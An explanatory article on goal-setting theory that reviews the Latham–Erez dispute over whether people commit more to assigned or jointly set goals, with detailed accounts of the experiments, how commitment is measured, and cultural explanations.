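# Commitment to assigned and jointly set goals: the Latham–Erez dispute, later evidence, and AI systems given tasks

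## What goal commitment is and how it is measured

Goal-setting theory is an account of motivation at work that the American psychologist Edwin Locke began in the 1960s and later developed with Gary Latham. Its core finding is that people who work towards a specific, difficult goal usually perform better than people in a do-best condition, a comparison group told only to "do your best". Employers use goal setting widely. A 1992 survey of 1,331 organisations, cited in Wray's (2001) doctoral thesis on workplace goals, found goal-setting systems in 79 per cent of British organisations.

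Researchers have long disagreed about whether people commit more strongly to goals they helped set than to goals they were assigned. Latham found that assigned goals did as well as jointly set ones, while Erez found that participation raised commitment. In the 1980s the two designed four experiments together, with Locke as mediator, and traced most of the conflict to how the assigned goals were worded. Similar questions now arise about goals that chatbots write for people and tasks that people give AI systems.

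A person working toward a goal compares what she has done with the goal and keeps up the effort while she falls short. If she isn't committed to a target of twelve and privately lowers it to eight, she loses that reason to keep going once she reaches eight. People have the most reason to lower a goal when it is hard, so commitment matters most for hard goals. Psychologists call commitment a moderator because it changes how strongly a goal's difficulty affects performance.

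In a passage that Wray quotes, Locke, Latham and Erez called it "virtually axiomatic" in 1988 that goal setting does not work without commitment. This makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can blame low commitment whenever a difficult goal fails to raise performance. Nobody can check that explanation unless the experimenter measured commitment separately. John Hollenbeck and Howard Klein had already advised researchers in 1987 to measure it in every goal-setting study, including those with some other purpose.

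### Commitment, acceptance and compliance

Goal commitment is the determination to reach a goal and the unwillingness to abandon or lower it. According to *Is there a general factor in goal commitment?* (van Lill, Roodt and de Bruin, 2020), Locke's 1968 definition combined continued effort with an unwillingness to abandon the goal. In 1981, Campion and Lord added an unwillingness to lower it.

Earlier researchers often wrote of goal acceptance instead of goal commitment. Erez did so herself in *The role of goal acceptance in goal setting and task performance* (1983), a paper with Frederick Kanfer on how to influence workers' acceptance at each stage from setting a goal to attaining it. Several researchers used the two terms interchangeably, as Gescheidle (1989) noted in *Toward an Understanding of Goal Commitment*, a review for the US Air Force. But a person can accept a goal without staying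 committed to it. Kollar, in *Test of a Goal Model*, a dissertation on health programmes, describes acceptance as "initial agreement with a goal". For example, an employee can sincerely agree to a sales target in January and abandon it by March.

Some evidence supports the distinction between acceptance and commitment. Renn, Danehower and colleagues (1999), in *Further examination of the measurement properties of Leifer & McGannon's (1986) ... Scales*, studied 196 employees in a two-year goal-setting programme, who answered separate questions on acceptance and on commitment. The answers fell into two clusters. Both were associated with better performance, but they related differently to participation. This is only one sample, but it bears directly on the Latham–Erez dispute, since two researchers could disagree about participation simply because one measured acceptance and the other commitment.

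Van Lill and colleagues, following a theory that Klein and others published in 2012, describe compliance as a decision to acquiesce, driven more by outside pressure than by the person's own will. A compliant worker and a committed one may behave identically while a supervisor is watching, but their behavior should differ once the supervisor leaves or the goal turns out to be harder than it looked.

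### Who sets the goal, and in what manner

An assigned goal comes from someone else, and the person pursuing it has no say in it. A participatively set goal is one the person agrees on with a supervisor, an experimenter or a group. A self-set goal is one the person chooses alone. Gescheidle thought self-set goals the least interesting to researchers, because workers left to themselves may pick goals too easy to be useful to the organisation. He rated participation the most time-consuming method, since both sides have to accept the goal. According to Wray, Locke and Latham complained in 1990 that many social scientists regarded assigned goals as ineffective almost by definition, if not immoral.

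Assigned goals also differ in how they are presented. In the literature on this dispute, "tell" means assigning a goal briefly, with no explanation or encouragement. "Tell and sell" means assigning it with an explanation or a reason to think the person can reach it. A foreman who says "sort 300 parcels this shift" is telling. If he adds that the night crew sorted 300 last week on the same machines, he is telling and selling. This gives the workers a reason to think they can reach the goal, but no more say in setting it.

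Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can reach a given level on a given task. It is much narrower than general self-confidence. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people how sure they are of reaching each of a series of levels. A typist, for example, might be certain of managing 40 words a minute, fairly sure of 50 and doubtful of 60.

Self-efficacy is one of two broad sources of commitment in the model that Hollenbeck and Klein proposed in 1987. In their model, people commit when reaching the goal is attractive and they expect to reach it. They listed volition, the person's freedom in taking on the goal, among the influences on attractiveness, and a supportive supervisor among the influences on expectancy. If they were right, participation could raise commitment by making the goal more attractive, and encouragement could raise it by increasing expectancy. An experimenter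 who encourages only one group will then have trouble separating the two effects.

Wray's questionnaire data fit this picture fairly well. In her statistical model, either the value of a goal or the expectation of success could strengthen commitment. The origin of the goal was tied mainly to its value, and the person's sense of control mainly to the expectation of success. Gescheidle's survey of an Air Force organisation gives less support to participation. He had predicted that participation would be highly related to commitment, but the five significant influences were external rewards, self-efficacy, trust, expectancy and competition, with competition negatively related to commitment. Both studies rely on what employees reported about their goals. Neither made the comparison that matters for the dispute, which is between groups that an experimenter had assigned to different methods of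 setting goals.

### Holding difficulty constant

Comparisons of assigned and jointly set goals easily go wrong when the goals differ in difficulty. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether participation improves performance on an assembly task. One group discusses its goal and chooses 12 units an hour, and the experimenter assigns the other group 10. The participating group then averages 11.5 units and the assigned group 9.8. Harder goals produce more output whoever sets them, so the 1.7-unit difference doesn't show whether participation had any effect.

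The remedy is to hold difficulty constant. In this example, the experimenter waits until the participating group has chosen 12 and then assigns 12 to everyone else. If the gap disappears, the difference in goal level had caused it, but if a gap remains, the way the goal was set becomes a plausible cause. Unequal goals can also hide a real effect of participation. If the participants had chosen 10 while the others were assigned 12, equal output might mean that participation had made up for the easier goal.

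Commitment scores must be compared with the same care, because people find it easier to stay determined about a goal of 10 than about one of 12. An experiment that equalises the goals tests only whether having a say adds anything beyond the number chosen. If workers who have a say tend to choose harder goals, that benefits their employer, but the experiment will not measure this benefit of participation. The groups also need to be alike in skill, because 12 units may be comfortable for a practised worker and out of reach for a beginner.

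### Restriction of range

Another problem, restriction of range, can hide a real link between commitment and performance. It occurs when scores on a measure vary too little for the measure's relation to anything else to show.

In an invented task, each extra point of commitment, on a scale from 1 to 5, adds two units of output. Differences in skill and luck also cause output to vary, with a standard deviation of four units. If equal numbers of people give each answer from 1 to 5, commitment accounts for a third of the variance in output, and the correlation between the two is about 0.58. If half the people answer 4 and the other half 5, each point of commitment still adds two units, but commitment accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance, and the correlation drops to 0.24. With thirty participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual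 standard, so the experimenter would probably report that commitment made no difference.

This is likely in a laboratory, where volunteers have already agreed to do what the experimenter wants. In his Purdue University dissertation, *The Role of Commitment in the Success of Goal Setting*, Rakestraw argued that most of the failures to confirm Locke's account occurred because researchers had been unable to find or create enough variation in commitment to test it. To produce that variation, he assigned people goals on an anagram task and varied how likely they thought success was and how much they valued it.

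### The questionnaires

Nearly all of this research measures commitment by asking people about it. In the early 1980s, research teams had no standard set of questions and used short questionnaires that differed from study to study. Klein et al. (2001), in *The assessment of goal commitment*, judged that this inconsistency had held the early work back. It also makes the older studies hard to compare, because when one team reports high commitment under assigned goals and another reports low, part of the gap may come from differences in the questions.

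The most common measure became a nine-item scale that Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein published in 1989. They intended the nine answers to add up to a single score, but DeShon and Landis doubted that they did in *The Dimensionality of the Hollenbeck, Williams, and Klein (1989) Measure* (1997). According to van Lill and colleagues, DeShon and Landis found two clusters in the answers, one about commitment itself and one about people's thinking on whether they would attain the goal.

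Somebody can be determined to reach a goal and still think it probably out of reach, especially on a complex task. If a scale mixes determination with belief that the goal is attainable, a supervisor who persuades workers that a goal is realistic will raise their scores even if their determination has not changed. A comparison of "tell" with "tell and sell" would be especially prone to this error.

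Klein and Hollenbeck settled the matter by writing the 2001 paper with their critic, Richard DeShon. They pooled 17 independent samples with 2,918 people and combined meta-analysis, which merges the results of many studies, with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers to several questions vary together as they would if one underlying quantity drove them all. Five items passed, and Klein et al. found that this shorter scale measures one thing and works equivalently whenever researchers administer it, on simple and complex tasks, and for goals of different origin. The equivalence across origins matters most here. Without it, a difference in scores between people with assigned goals and people with jointly set ones might only mean that the two groups understood the questions differently, a possibility that remains open for studies from before 1989.

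In 2014, Klein and three colleagues published a four-item measure of commitment to any target, such as an employer, a team or a goal. Respondents rate how committed and how dedicated they are, how much they care, and to what extent they have "chosen to be committed". Ohio State University, which hosts the questionnaire, supplies a five-point answer scale and suggests seven points where restricted variance is a concern. The item about choice should be used with some caution in studies of participation. It is about the choice to commit, but people whose boss picked the goal may well think it is about who picked the goal, and give a low rating for that reason alone.

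Van Lill and colleagues disagreed that shorter scales are better, arguing that successive cuts had left little besides the element of will. They asked some 450 working adults 18 questions about goals set by managers. Most of the respondents worked in six organisations with head offices in South Africa. Besides will, the questions covered feelings about the goals and intentions to act, including willingness to neglect other tasks to pursue the goals. One general factor underlay all the answers, alongside smaller clusters. This suggests that a single total score is a reasonable summary, but the survey took place only once and did not measure performance.

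### What self-report misses

Even a good questionnaire records only what people are willing and able to report. A volunteer may claim commitment out of politeness, and an employee may do so because the boss might see the form. The answers also depend on timing, since those given before the work starts are close to statements of intention and those given afterwards may reflect how well the work went.

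Researchers can instead look for signs of commitment in what people do, guided by its definition. The most direct sign is persistence, meaning how long someone keeps working towards the goal after setbacks or when nobody is watching. Another is whether the person lowers the goal when free to do so. In 1991, Tubbs and Dahl proposed a related measure, the discrepancy between the assigned goal and the person's own goal. If the assigned goal is 20 and a worker is aiming for 14, the discrepancy is 6, and a larger discrepancy means weaker commitment. This measure avoids asking about commitment directly, but the researcher still has to ask for the personal goal.

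Tubbs and Dahl thought discrepancy measures were better than self-reports. Wright, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994), in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Goal Commitment*, reanalysed their data and disagreed, arguing that comparing the two kinds of measure without controlling for ability leads to wrong conclusions. For example, if two workers are assigned a goal of 20, the slow one aims for 14 because that is what she can do, and produces about 14, while the fast one aims for 20 and produces about 20. The discrepancy between assigned and personal goals predicts output very well here because it reflects differences in skill, though the slow worker may be trying just as hard.

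Persistence and refusal to lower a goal have similar weaknesses as measures of commitment. People can keep at a task because they enjoy it or because the pay is good, and someone who lowers a goal after a machine breaks down may only have recognised that the original target is no longer possible.

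## Latham's studies, in which assigned goals did as well

In 1965, Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French published research on how General Electric appraised its managers. Meyer concluded that performance depended less on who set a manager's goal than on whether the manager had a specific goal. French had earlier supplied some of the best-known evidence for participation. In 1948, he and Lester Coch reported that output in a pajama factory rose most where all the workers had a say in redesigning their jobs, and less where only their delegates did. But the workers also had a say in setting goals, so the goals themselves might have raised output.

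The General Electric research was also weak evidence. Latham and Steele (1982), in *The Motivational Effects of Participation Versus Goal Setting on Performance*, noted that its attempt to give managers a say had not always succeeded, that it had no objective measure of performance, and that significance tests did not always support its conclusions.

Latham began by trying participation. He was staff psychologist at Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, and had already found that logging crews with a specific, high goal cut more wood than crews urged to do their best. Senior managers then asked him how to get more out of goal setting. Latham (2001) recalls in *The Reciprocal Transfer of Learning from Journals to Practice* that he told them to abandon assigned goals and let workers help set them. He took this advice from Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who wanted managers to involve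 employees in decisions.

### The woods workers

In 1975, Latham and Gary Yukl compared assigned and jointly set goals among 24 logging crews in the American South, the less educated of the two samples in their study. Some crews agreed on a goal with their supervisor, some received a specific, hard goal from him, and the rest were told only to do their best. The crews that helped set their goals produced more wood per hour, measured in cunits (100 cubic feet), than either of the other groups.

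The participating crews had also set themselves harder goals than the supervisors assigned, which could account for the extra wood. But they also reached their goals more often, and harder goals should normally be harder to reach. Latham and Yukl inferred that participation might have made the crews accept their goals more fully, but they couldn't check this because they hadn't measured acceptance or commitment.

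In the better educated sample, the method of setting goals made no difference to performance. Local management was in transition and gave the programme little time, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of participation. The following year, Latham and Yukl compared assigned and jointly set goals among 45 typists and found no significant difference in lines typed per hour. This time the goals were about equally difficult in the two groups.

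### The engineers and scientists

Latham's next study grew out of an argument among Weyerhaeuser's four directors of research and development, whom senior management had asked to get better work from their staff. One director wanted to use praise, another public recognition and a third money. The third also thought it insulting to ask scientists with graduate degrees to set goals. A reader of the *Harvard Business Review* insisted that the scientists should help set their goals, while a colleague pointed out that the directors themselves were assigned goals and saw no reason why their scientists shouldn't be. They bet on who was right.

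Latham, Terence Mitchell and Dennis Dossett tested the argument in an experiment published in 1978. They crossed three kinds of goal (assigned, participatively set and do-best) with three rewards (praise, public recognition and money), making nine groups. Mitchell worried that people in different groups would discuss how they were being treated, so the team added a comparison group in Oklahoma. The study covered 132 engineers and scientists. For six months after each person's appraisal, trained supervisors recorded how often that person did the things a job analysis had identified as marks of excellent work.

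Only the people who helped set their goals improved significantly more than the do-best and comparison groups. The directors who had expected participation to work better could reasonably have taken this as confirmation. Latham and his colleagues read the result differently because they had measured goal acceptance for the first time, and it did not differ significantly between the assigned and participating groups. But the participating engineers had set significantly higher goals than the supervisors assigned, and higher goals went with better performance. The team concluded that participation may matter only because it leads to higher goals.

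That conclusion went somewhat beyond the data. An able engineer may set a high goal and perform well without the goal causing the performance. Latham had to hold goal difficulty constant to find out whether participation did anything besides raise the goal.

### Experiments with equal goals

In 1979, Latham and Lise Saari compared assigned and participatively set goals among 60 students who listed ideas in a brainstorming task. Once a student in the participative group had agreed on a goal, the experimenter assigned the same number to a student in another group. The two groups performed equally well, and both outperformed students told to do their best. In each of the two goal groups, 17 of the 20 students met or exceeded their goals. Ten judges who did not know the purpose of the experiment rated the quality of the ideas and also found no significant difference.

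Dossett, Latham and Mitchell repeated the comparison in the same year with typists at work. Sixty took a selection test, and those with assigned and jointly set goals did not differ significantly in acceptance or performance. Another 28, matched on ability, received goals at a performance appraisal. At the first follow-up, those with assigned goals performed slightly better, a marginally significant difference that later disappeared. Latham, Steele and Saari (1981), in *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, add that acceptance was at first significantly higher among the typists with assigned goals, the opposite of what advocates of participation would expect. In 2001, Latham remembered these studies differently, with assigned goals ahead in the first and participation ahead in the second. The accounts from 1981 and 1982 are probably more reliable, because they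 are more detailed and were written much closer to the event.

Latham and Marshall (1982) used the design in a government agency that wanted to define good supervision. Employees had 20 minutes to list behaviors that separate effective supervisors from ineffective ones. Some set their own goal for the number of behaviors, some agreed on one with an experimenter, and others were assigned a goal that a colleague in the second group had agreed on. In later summaries, Latham and colleagues put the number of employees at 76, while Latham and Steele put it at 57. Both summaries report no significant difference among the three groups in goal acceptance or performance.

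The correlation between goal difficulty and performance was 0.62 for participatively set goals, 0.69 for self-set goals and 0.74 for assigned goals. The correlation for assigned goals is the most informative. When employees have a say, the abler ones may simply choose higher goals, so ability could explain some of the correlation. The experimenters assigned goals without regard to ability, so the strong correlation in that group suggests that the difficulty of the goal itself made people work harder.

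### The arithmetic experiment

Latham and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in all these comparisons. Latham had made the goals equal and then looked for a difference, which meant testing a null hypothesis, and an experiment that is too small or too noisy can miss a real difference. In most of the experiments, goals were also assigned without regard to ability.

In the new experiment, 86 students each worked alone in an office. They averaged sets of seven ratings to two decimal places and converted each average into a letter grade for a supervisor. The researchers had invented the supervisors, but to make the work seem important, the experimenter told students that a local company needed the results and that errors could affect a supervisor's pay or promotion. After a five-minute pretest, each student had 20 minutes to produce as many grades as possible.

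The study had four groups. Students in the first agreed on a difficult but attainable goal with the experimenter. Each student in the second received one of these goals at random, and each student in the third received the goal of a first-group student with a similar pretest score. The average goal in all three groups was 43.45 grades. Students in the fourth group received goals from the top quarter of those set in the first group, and their goals averaged 54.80.

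After adjustment for pretest scores, the students with the hardest goals produced an average of 53.40 grades, and each of the other three groups averaged between 46 and 48. Participation in setting goals made no significant difference when the goals were equal, and students with hard assigned goals significantly outperformed students who had helped set easier ones. Matching the goals to ability also made little difference, so the flaw in the earlier experiments was probably not serious.

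The evidence for the hard goals is weaker than it looks from these averages. When the researchers tested all four groups together, the differences were not significant, so their claim depends on a comparison they had planned in advance between two of the groups. The experiment also only partly resolves the worry about null results, because it was sensitive enough to detect the effect of raising a goal by about a quarter, but participation could have a smaller effect that it would miss.

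### The toy-assembly experiment

Critics had also pointed out that in all these studies the participants had a say about a goal, so nobody knew what effect a say in other decisions would have. Latham and Timothy Steele therefore separated the two kinds of participation in an experiment with 72 students, which they reported in 1982 and published in a journal in 1983.

The students played employees of a small toy manufacturer and stapled pieces of paper into toys for 20 minutes. Half chose which of three toys to make, how to put it together and when to take two one-minute breaks. The other half had to follow earlier students' choices. Within each half, a third of the students helped set a goal, a third were assigned one and a third were told only to do their best.

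Latham and Steele needed assigned goals that were as hard as the participatively set ones and also suited each student's ability. They first had 30 other students set goals participatively and calculated the average ratio of their goals to their scores on a four-minute pretest. They then multiplied the pretest score of each student who was to be assigned a goal by that ratio. If the ratio had been six, for example, a student who made seven toys in the pretest would have received a goal of 42.

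The researchers counted staples rather than toys, because a half-finished toy was still work. A complete toy took eight staples. These are the average numbers of staples, adjusted for pretest performance:

| | Participatively set goal | Assigned goal | Do-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student made the task decisions | 325.6 | 318.5 | 283.1 |
| Student followed someone else's decisions | 324.4 | 318.0 | 300.0 |

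People who helped set their goals outproduced those with assigned goals by about seven staples, less than one toy, and the difference was not significant. Having a say in task decisions also made no significant difference. People with either kind of goal produced three or four more toys than those told to do their best.

On a scale from 1 to 5, students who took part in setting their goal rated their influence over it at 4.15 on average, against 1.35 for those with assigned goals. It is therefore hard to argue that participation failed because the students didn't believe they had a say. Yet goal acceptance, which the researchers measured partly by asking students how committed they had been, did not differ significantly between the groups.

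### Why people accepted the assigned goals

In the 1988 monograph on their joint experiments, Latham, Erez and Locke counted nine experiments by Latham and his colleagues after 1975. In eight of them, assigned and jointly set goals produced virtually the same performance when goal difficulty was held constant. The exception was a second brainstorming study by Latham and Saari. Its instructions were confusing, and the people who helped set their goals may have done better because they asked more questions.

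Latham and Steele also list nine studies after 1975. If these are the nine in the tally, the experimenters deliberately equalised the goals in only seven. In the other two, the 45 typists' goals happened to be similar, and the engineers' goals were clearly different. The groups were also small. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experimenter has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large. Still, so many experiments are unlikely to have all missed even a moderate benefit of participation. The small differences they did find slightly favoured participation in the toy experiment and assigned goals in the typists' appraisals.

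Latham explained the results by how people normally respond to authority. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, had argued that all employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they will follow without questioning the boss's right to give them. An office worker will file the invoices before the letters if asked to, but may well object to working every weekend. Latham thought that a reasonable goal falls inside this zone, so people commit to it without needing a say in setting it.

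He also drew on Likert's principle of supportive relationships, which says that people respond well to a boss who treats them with consideration and shows confidence in them. Likert wanted managers to combine this support with participation, but Latham thought support was usually enough, and he provided it in his experiments. The experimenter in the toy study shook hands with the students, invited questions and asked them to do things rather than telling them to. The students rated his supportiveness at 5.93 out of 7.

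The arithmetic experiment suggests that the zone can be fairly wide. The hardest assigned goals were about a quarter higher than the participatively set ones, and the students recognised that they were harder, but only four students in that group did not accept them. Three of the students who had helped to set their goals did not accept them either.

These studies cannot test the other half of Latham's explanation, that commitment would fall if the goal were unreasonable or the boss unsupportive, because commitment was high in almost all of them. According to the 1988 monograph, the widest range in any one study was from 3.63 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. Rakestraw complained of this restriction of range. If participation helps mainly by winning over people who would otherwise resist a goal, it could have helped very little in these studies.

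Individual scores varied more than the averages did. Latham and Steele (1983), in the journal version of the toy study, state that all subjects accepted their goals. The average score was 3.89 with a standard deviation of 0.69, so if scores followed a bell curve, about one in ten of the students with goals scored below the midpoint of the scale.

In the arithmetic experiment, Latham and colleagues left 14 students across the four groups out of the performance analysis because those students had not accepted their goals. This made sense for testing the effect of difficulty, but it removed the students whose performance could best have shown the effect of low commitment.

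## Erez's studies, in which participation raised commitment

The research that favoured participation began with changes people were inclined to resist, whereas the people in Latham's experiments had little reason to refuse their goals. During the Second World War, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin looked for ways to change what Americans ate. In *Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), he described two experiments on "group decision", a method in which people discuss a proposal freely and then settle on definite goals for action.

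### Lewin's group decisions

Ben Willerman ran the first experiment in the spring of 1942, in eight student dormitories at the State University of Iowa. He paired dormitories that ate similar proportions of whole wheat bread. In one dormitory of each pair, the students decided how far to raise that proportion over the following week. Students in the other heard a letter asking them to make the same change. Willerman therefore held difficulty constant more than thirty years before Latham and Saari did.

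The two dormitories that chose goals of 66 and 90 per cent reached them, and the dormitories paired with them did not. The consumption records were poor, partly because some dormitories ran short of one kind of bread, so the questionnaire answers are more informative. Students rated their eagerness to succeed on a scale from −4 to +4. In the pair with the 66 per cent goal, the average was 2.5 where students had chosen the goal and 1.9 where they had been asked to meet it. In the pair with the 90 per cent goal, the averages were 2.8 and 2.0.

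In the dormitories that received a request, eagerness also depended on which bread students preferred. It averaged 2.3 among students who much preferred whole wheat and 1.3 among those who much preferred white. In three of the dormitories that made their own decision, the corresponding averages were 3.2 and 3.3, although four students with a very strong preference for white bread were less eager.

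The fourth dormitory argued bitterly and decided by a small majority to eat only whole wheat. Its members rated their eagerness at 1.0, compared with 2.0 in the partner dormitory, and most thought the goal was too high. The outvoted students had taken part in the decision but still got a goal they didn't want. The requests caused little resentment, and about 80 per cent of the students who received one thought the level was right, much as Latham would have expected.

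The second experiment produced a far larger difference. It involved six groups of women taking Red Cross nursing courses in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, most of whom rarely or never served kidneys, brains or hearts. Three groups heard a nutritionist lecture on these meats. In the other three, Alex Bavelas, one of Lewin's students, led a discussion of why families disliked them, and the nutritionist answered the objections. The women then voted on whether to try one in the coming week. A week later, interviewers found that 52 per cent of the women in the discussion groups had served at least one of the meats, against 10 per cent of those in the lecture groups.

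Lewin thought that the decision had a "freezing" effect. He argued that a lecture leaves many courses of action open, whereas a decision commits a person to one. But the women who voted also had a specific goal with a deadline, while the lecture audience had only general encouragement, so some of the difference may come from the usual advantage of a specific goal. The dormitory experiment is the better test of participation, and it found much smaller differences in eagerness.

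### The pajama factory

Lewin's students introduced group decision to industry at the Harwood pajama factory in Marion, Virginia, whose owner, Alfred Marrow, had also studied with him. In 1942 and 1943, Bavelas let groups of workers decide their own output, and Lewin announced a substantial and permanent rise in production. According to *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018), the improvement did not appear in the rest of the factory. When French tried to repeat the experiments, he got "very different" results, which he attributed to the difficulty of learning a democratic style of leadership.

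The experiment that French and Coch, the factory's personnel manager, reported in 1948 probably began in June 1947. Managers changed the jobs and piece rates of several small groups of workers. They called 18 pressers into an office, told them that competition made the change necessary and let them ask questions. A group of 13 pajama folders received more information and chose delegates to help design the new job and set its rates. In two other groups, of eight and seven workers, everybody took part in the design and rate setting.

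The pressers restricted their output and filed grievances over the piece rate, and three of the 18 quit within 40 days. Managers then broke up the group. About two and a half months later they brought 13 of the pressers back for a new job of similar difficulty, this time with full participation, and the pressers quickly reached the required efficiency. This second trial is the most persuasive part of the study because the same people responded so differently. It isn't conclusive, since those who had left were missing and the others had spent the interval scattered around the factory.

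The pressers were also an odd choice of comparison group. Lewin had already described them as a close-knit group that held production to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced too much. That member produced as many as 92 units a day when she worked alone. Managers might have met less resistance if they had announced the change in the same way to a less united group.

The groups with a say also received a better explanation. Coch and French showed them two garments and told them that one had sold in 1946 for twice what the other sold for in 1947. The pressers, who had no say, heard only a general statement about competition. In the terms of the later dispute, the experimenters therefore compared something close to "tell" with participation plus a good deal of selling.

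The explanation may have been misleading. Desmond and Wilson point out that American consumer prices rose by 17 per cent between June 1946 and March 1947, and doubt that a trained union official would have accepted a story about halved prices. The workers had recently voted for a union to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, one of its officials, later said that the union did not know about the experiment. Marrow thought this unlikely, though he agreed that nobody had announced the research.

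The pressers may therefore have been objecting to a change in pay that bypassed their union, as well as to having no say in a goal. Coch and French also did not measure whether anyone accepted the new production rates. Their study gave later researchers good reason to think that participation could overcome resistance, but it could not show whether participation did so by increasing commitment.

### The two-step model

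Miriam Erez, a psychologist at the Technion in Haifa, studied why people accept goals. In *The role of goal acceptance in goal setting and task performance*, she and Kanfer argued that people accept goals more readily when they do not see them as imposed. Participation is one way to avoid that impression. On this view, a manager should gain little by consulting her staff after she has plainly made up her mind, because they will still see the goal as imposed.

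Erez also had evidence that acceptance mattered for performance. In 1984, she and Isaac Zidon gave Israeli technicians and engineers a series of increasingly difficult goals. Performance rose with difficulty as long as people accepted the goals, but fell with difficulty once they rejected them. A study in which everyone accepts the goals would show only the rise in performance.

In 1985, Erez, Christopher Earley and Charles Hulin combined the two ideas, proposing that participation raises acceptance, which then raises performance. In their model, how much participation improves performance depends on both steps.

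In a hypothetical scheduling task, each extra point of goal acceptance on a seven-point scale adds two completed schedules. If people accept assigned goals at an average of 3.5 and participatively set goals at 5.5, participation adds four schedules. If a friendly experimenter has already raised acceptance of the assigned goals to 5.4, participation adds only a fifth of a schedule. An experimenter would almost certainly miss an effect that small, even though each point of acceptance still adds two schedules.

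Erez and her colleagues tested the model in two studies. In the first, students drew up class schedules, and their acceptance of the goals ranged from 1.70 to 6.75 on a seven-point scale. This range covered about five-sixths of the scale, while the averages in Latham's studies fell within a narrow range. Erez had clearly found people who disliked their goals, partly because her instructions invited them to reject such goals.

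The results supported both steps. People who had a say in setting their goals accepted them more fully, and those who accepted their goals more fully performed better. Erez could therefore explain both her own positive results and Latham's null ones, since nearly everyone in Latham's experiments had accepted the assigned goals.

The evidence that participation raises acceptance of a goal is stronger than the evidence that acceptance raises performance. Experimenters can randomly assign people to have a say in a goal, but not to accept it. Ability could again explain the link between acceptance and performance, because a student who is good at scheduling may both accept a high goal and complete more schedules.

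Erez also measured acceptance rather than commitment, so the model's first step is better established for agreeing to a goal than for sticking with it.

### Having a say and talking in a group

Participation in Erez's studies usually meant a group discussion, whereas in most of Latham's, one person agreed on a goal with a supervisor or experimenter. A group discussion gives people a say, but it also lets them hear what others think they can manage and makes it awkward to back out afterwards. Lewin's experiments and the meetings at Harwood had also combined having a say with this kind of social influence.

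In 1986, Erez and Revital Arad independently varied whether people had a say in setting the goal and whether they took part in a group discussion. A person could discuss the work with others and then receive an assigned goal, or help set a goal without any group discussion. Each element helped, and people who had both did better than people who had only one.

This finding complicates both positions. If discussion helps even when people have no say in the goal, some of the benefit that Erez had credited to participation came from the group discussion. Latham could fairly object that a manager might hold a discussion, assign the goal anyway and still get part of the benefit. But having a say also helped by itself, which Latham's experiments with individuals had repeatedly failed to show.

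Lewin's fourth dormitory suggests a limit to the benefit of discussion. Most groups there reached a decision their members were willing to support, and the discussion probably strengthened that support. In a divided group, members can learn from discussion that many of their neighbours also dislike the goal. Erez and Arad's result is therefore better evidence for discussion that ends in agreement than for group meetings in general.

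### Culture and power distance

Latham had worked in North America and Erez did much of her research in Israel, so culture was an obvious possible explanation for their disagreement. In a book chapter, Erez (1986) contrasted two approaches to participation. Supporters of industrial democracy favoured it because it suited Western democratic values and people's need for autonomy and growth. Practical researchers asked which method of setting goals produced the best performance, but did not consider how social values affect whether people see a method as legitimate. Latham's experiments belong mostly to the practical tradition.

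Erez proposed that a method of setting goals works best where it fits the values people already hold. She tested this in three parts of the Israeli economy, in a study also published in 1986. Private firms placed little emphasis on participation. The Histadrut, the national trade-union federation, also owned companies and had a tradition of employees acting through elected representatives. The kibbutzim, communal settlements that ran farms and factories, made many decisions in meetings of all their members.

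Erez compared assigned goals, goals set through a representative and goals set by the whole group. Assigned goals worked best in the private sector, representation in the trade-union sector, and group participation in the kibbutzim. All three settings were in Israel, so the pattern does not depend on a difference between Israelis and Americans. The private-sector result also gives Latham some support.

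However, people choose where to work, and kibbutz members differed from employees of private firms in more than their attitude to participation. They often lived beside their colleagues and shared the proceeds of the work, and either fact could make a group's decision more binding on them. French and his colleagues had met a related problem when they repeated the Harwood research in a Norwegian factory and got weaker results. They suspected that Norwegian workers saw their union as the proper channel for having a say, and Erez later proposed much the same about the Histadrut.

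Erez and Earley compared the countries directly in 1987. They gave Israeli and American students goals by the same three methods and expected the Israelis to object more to assigned ones. One reason was power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal power in a society or organisation. In the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees, Israel scored 13 on power distance and the United States 40, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. People in a low-scoring country should be less likely to take for granted a boss's right to set goals.

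Participation raised both acceptance and performance overall. Culture made no significant difference to participation's effect on acceptance, the measure closest to commitment. When the goals were extremely difficult, though, assigning them seemed to hurt the Israelis' performance more than the Americans'.

Comparing Israel with the United States can't isolate power distance, because the two countries differ in many other ways. In 2002, Christina Sue-Chan and Mark Ong instead examined differences in power distance between individuals. Among people who scored low on it, assigned goals led to lower commitment and poorer performance than goals they helped set. This fits Erez's account better than a comparison of countries does, since people from the same country can differ widely in how readily they accept authority.

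Other research from Israel suggests that a clear goal can reduce the effect of culture. In *Is group productivity loss the rule or the exception?* (1996), Erez and Anit Somech had 63 managers from kibbutzim and 59 from cities evaluate résumés. Groups often achieve less than their members could, but here this happened only among the city managers, and only when they worked as a team with a do-best goal. The experiment did not compare assigned goals with participatively set ones, so it does not directly show which kind people commit to more strongly.

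Latham replied to the cultural explanation by arguing that researchers should first remove the procedural differences between his experiments and Erez's. The two had used different tasks and instructions and had organised participation differently, so a contrast between their results could not show that nationality was responsible. This objection applies less to the 1987 study, in which Erez and Earley used the same methods in both countries. But that study also weakens the cultural explanation, because participation raised acceptance among the Americans too. Nationality could not explain why American students would respond to participation in Erez's experiments but not in Latham's.

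## How the joint experiments were designed, and the first two

Latham's objection could be tested. If differences in procedure explained why he and Erez disagreed, they could identify those differences, build them into the same experiments and see which ones changed the results.

To do this, they met face to face, with Locke as mediator, because published method sections rarely record everything an experimenter says to participants. Each reviewed the other's studies, and together they listed possible reasons for the conflicting results. In a column for SIOP, the American society of industrial and organisational psychologists, Christopher Castille writes that some of their hypotheses could only have come from such a collaboration.

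Locke had started goal-setting theory, so he was not an outsider. But the theory's core finding did not depend on whether Latham or Erez was right. More importantly, both of them trusted him.

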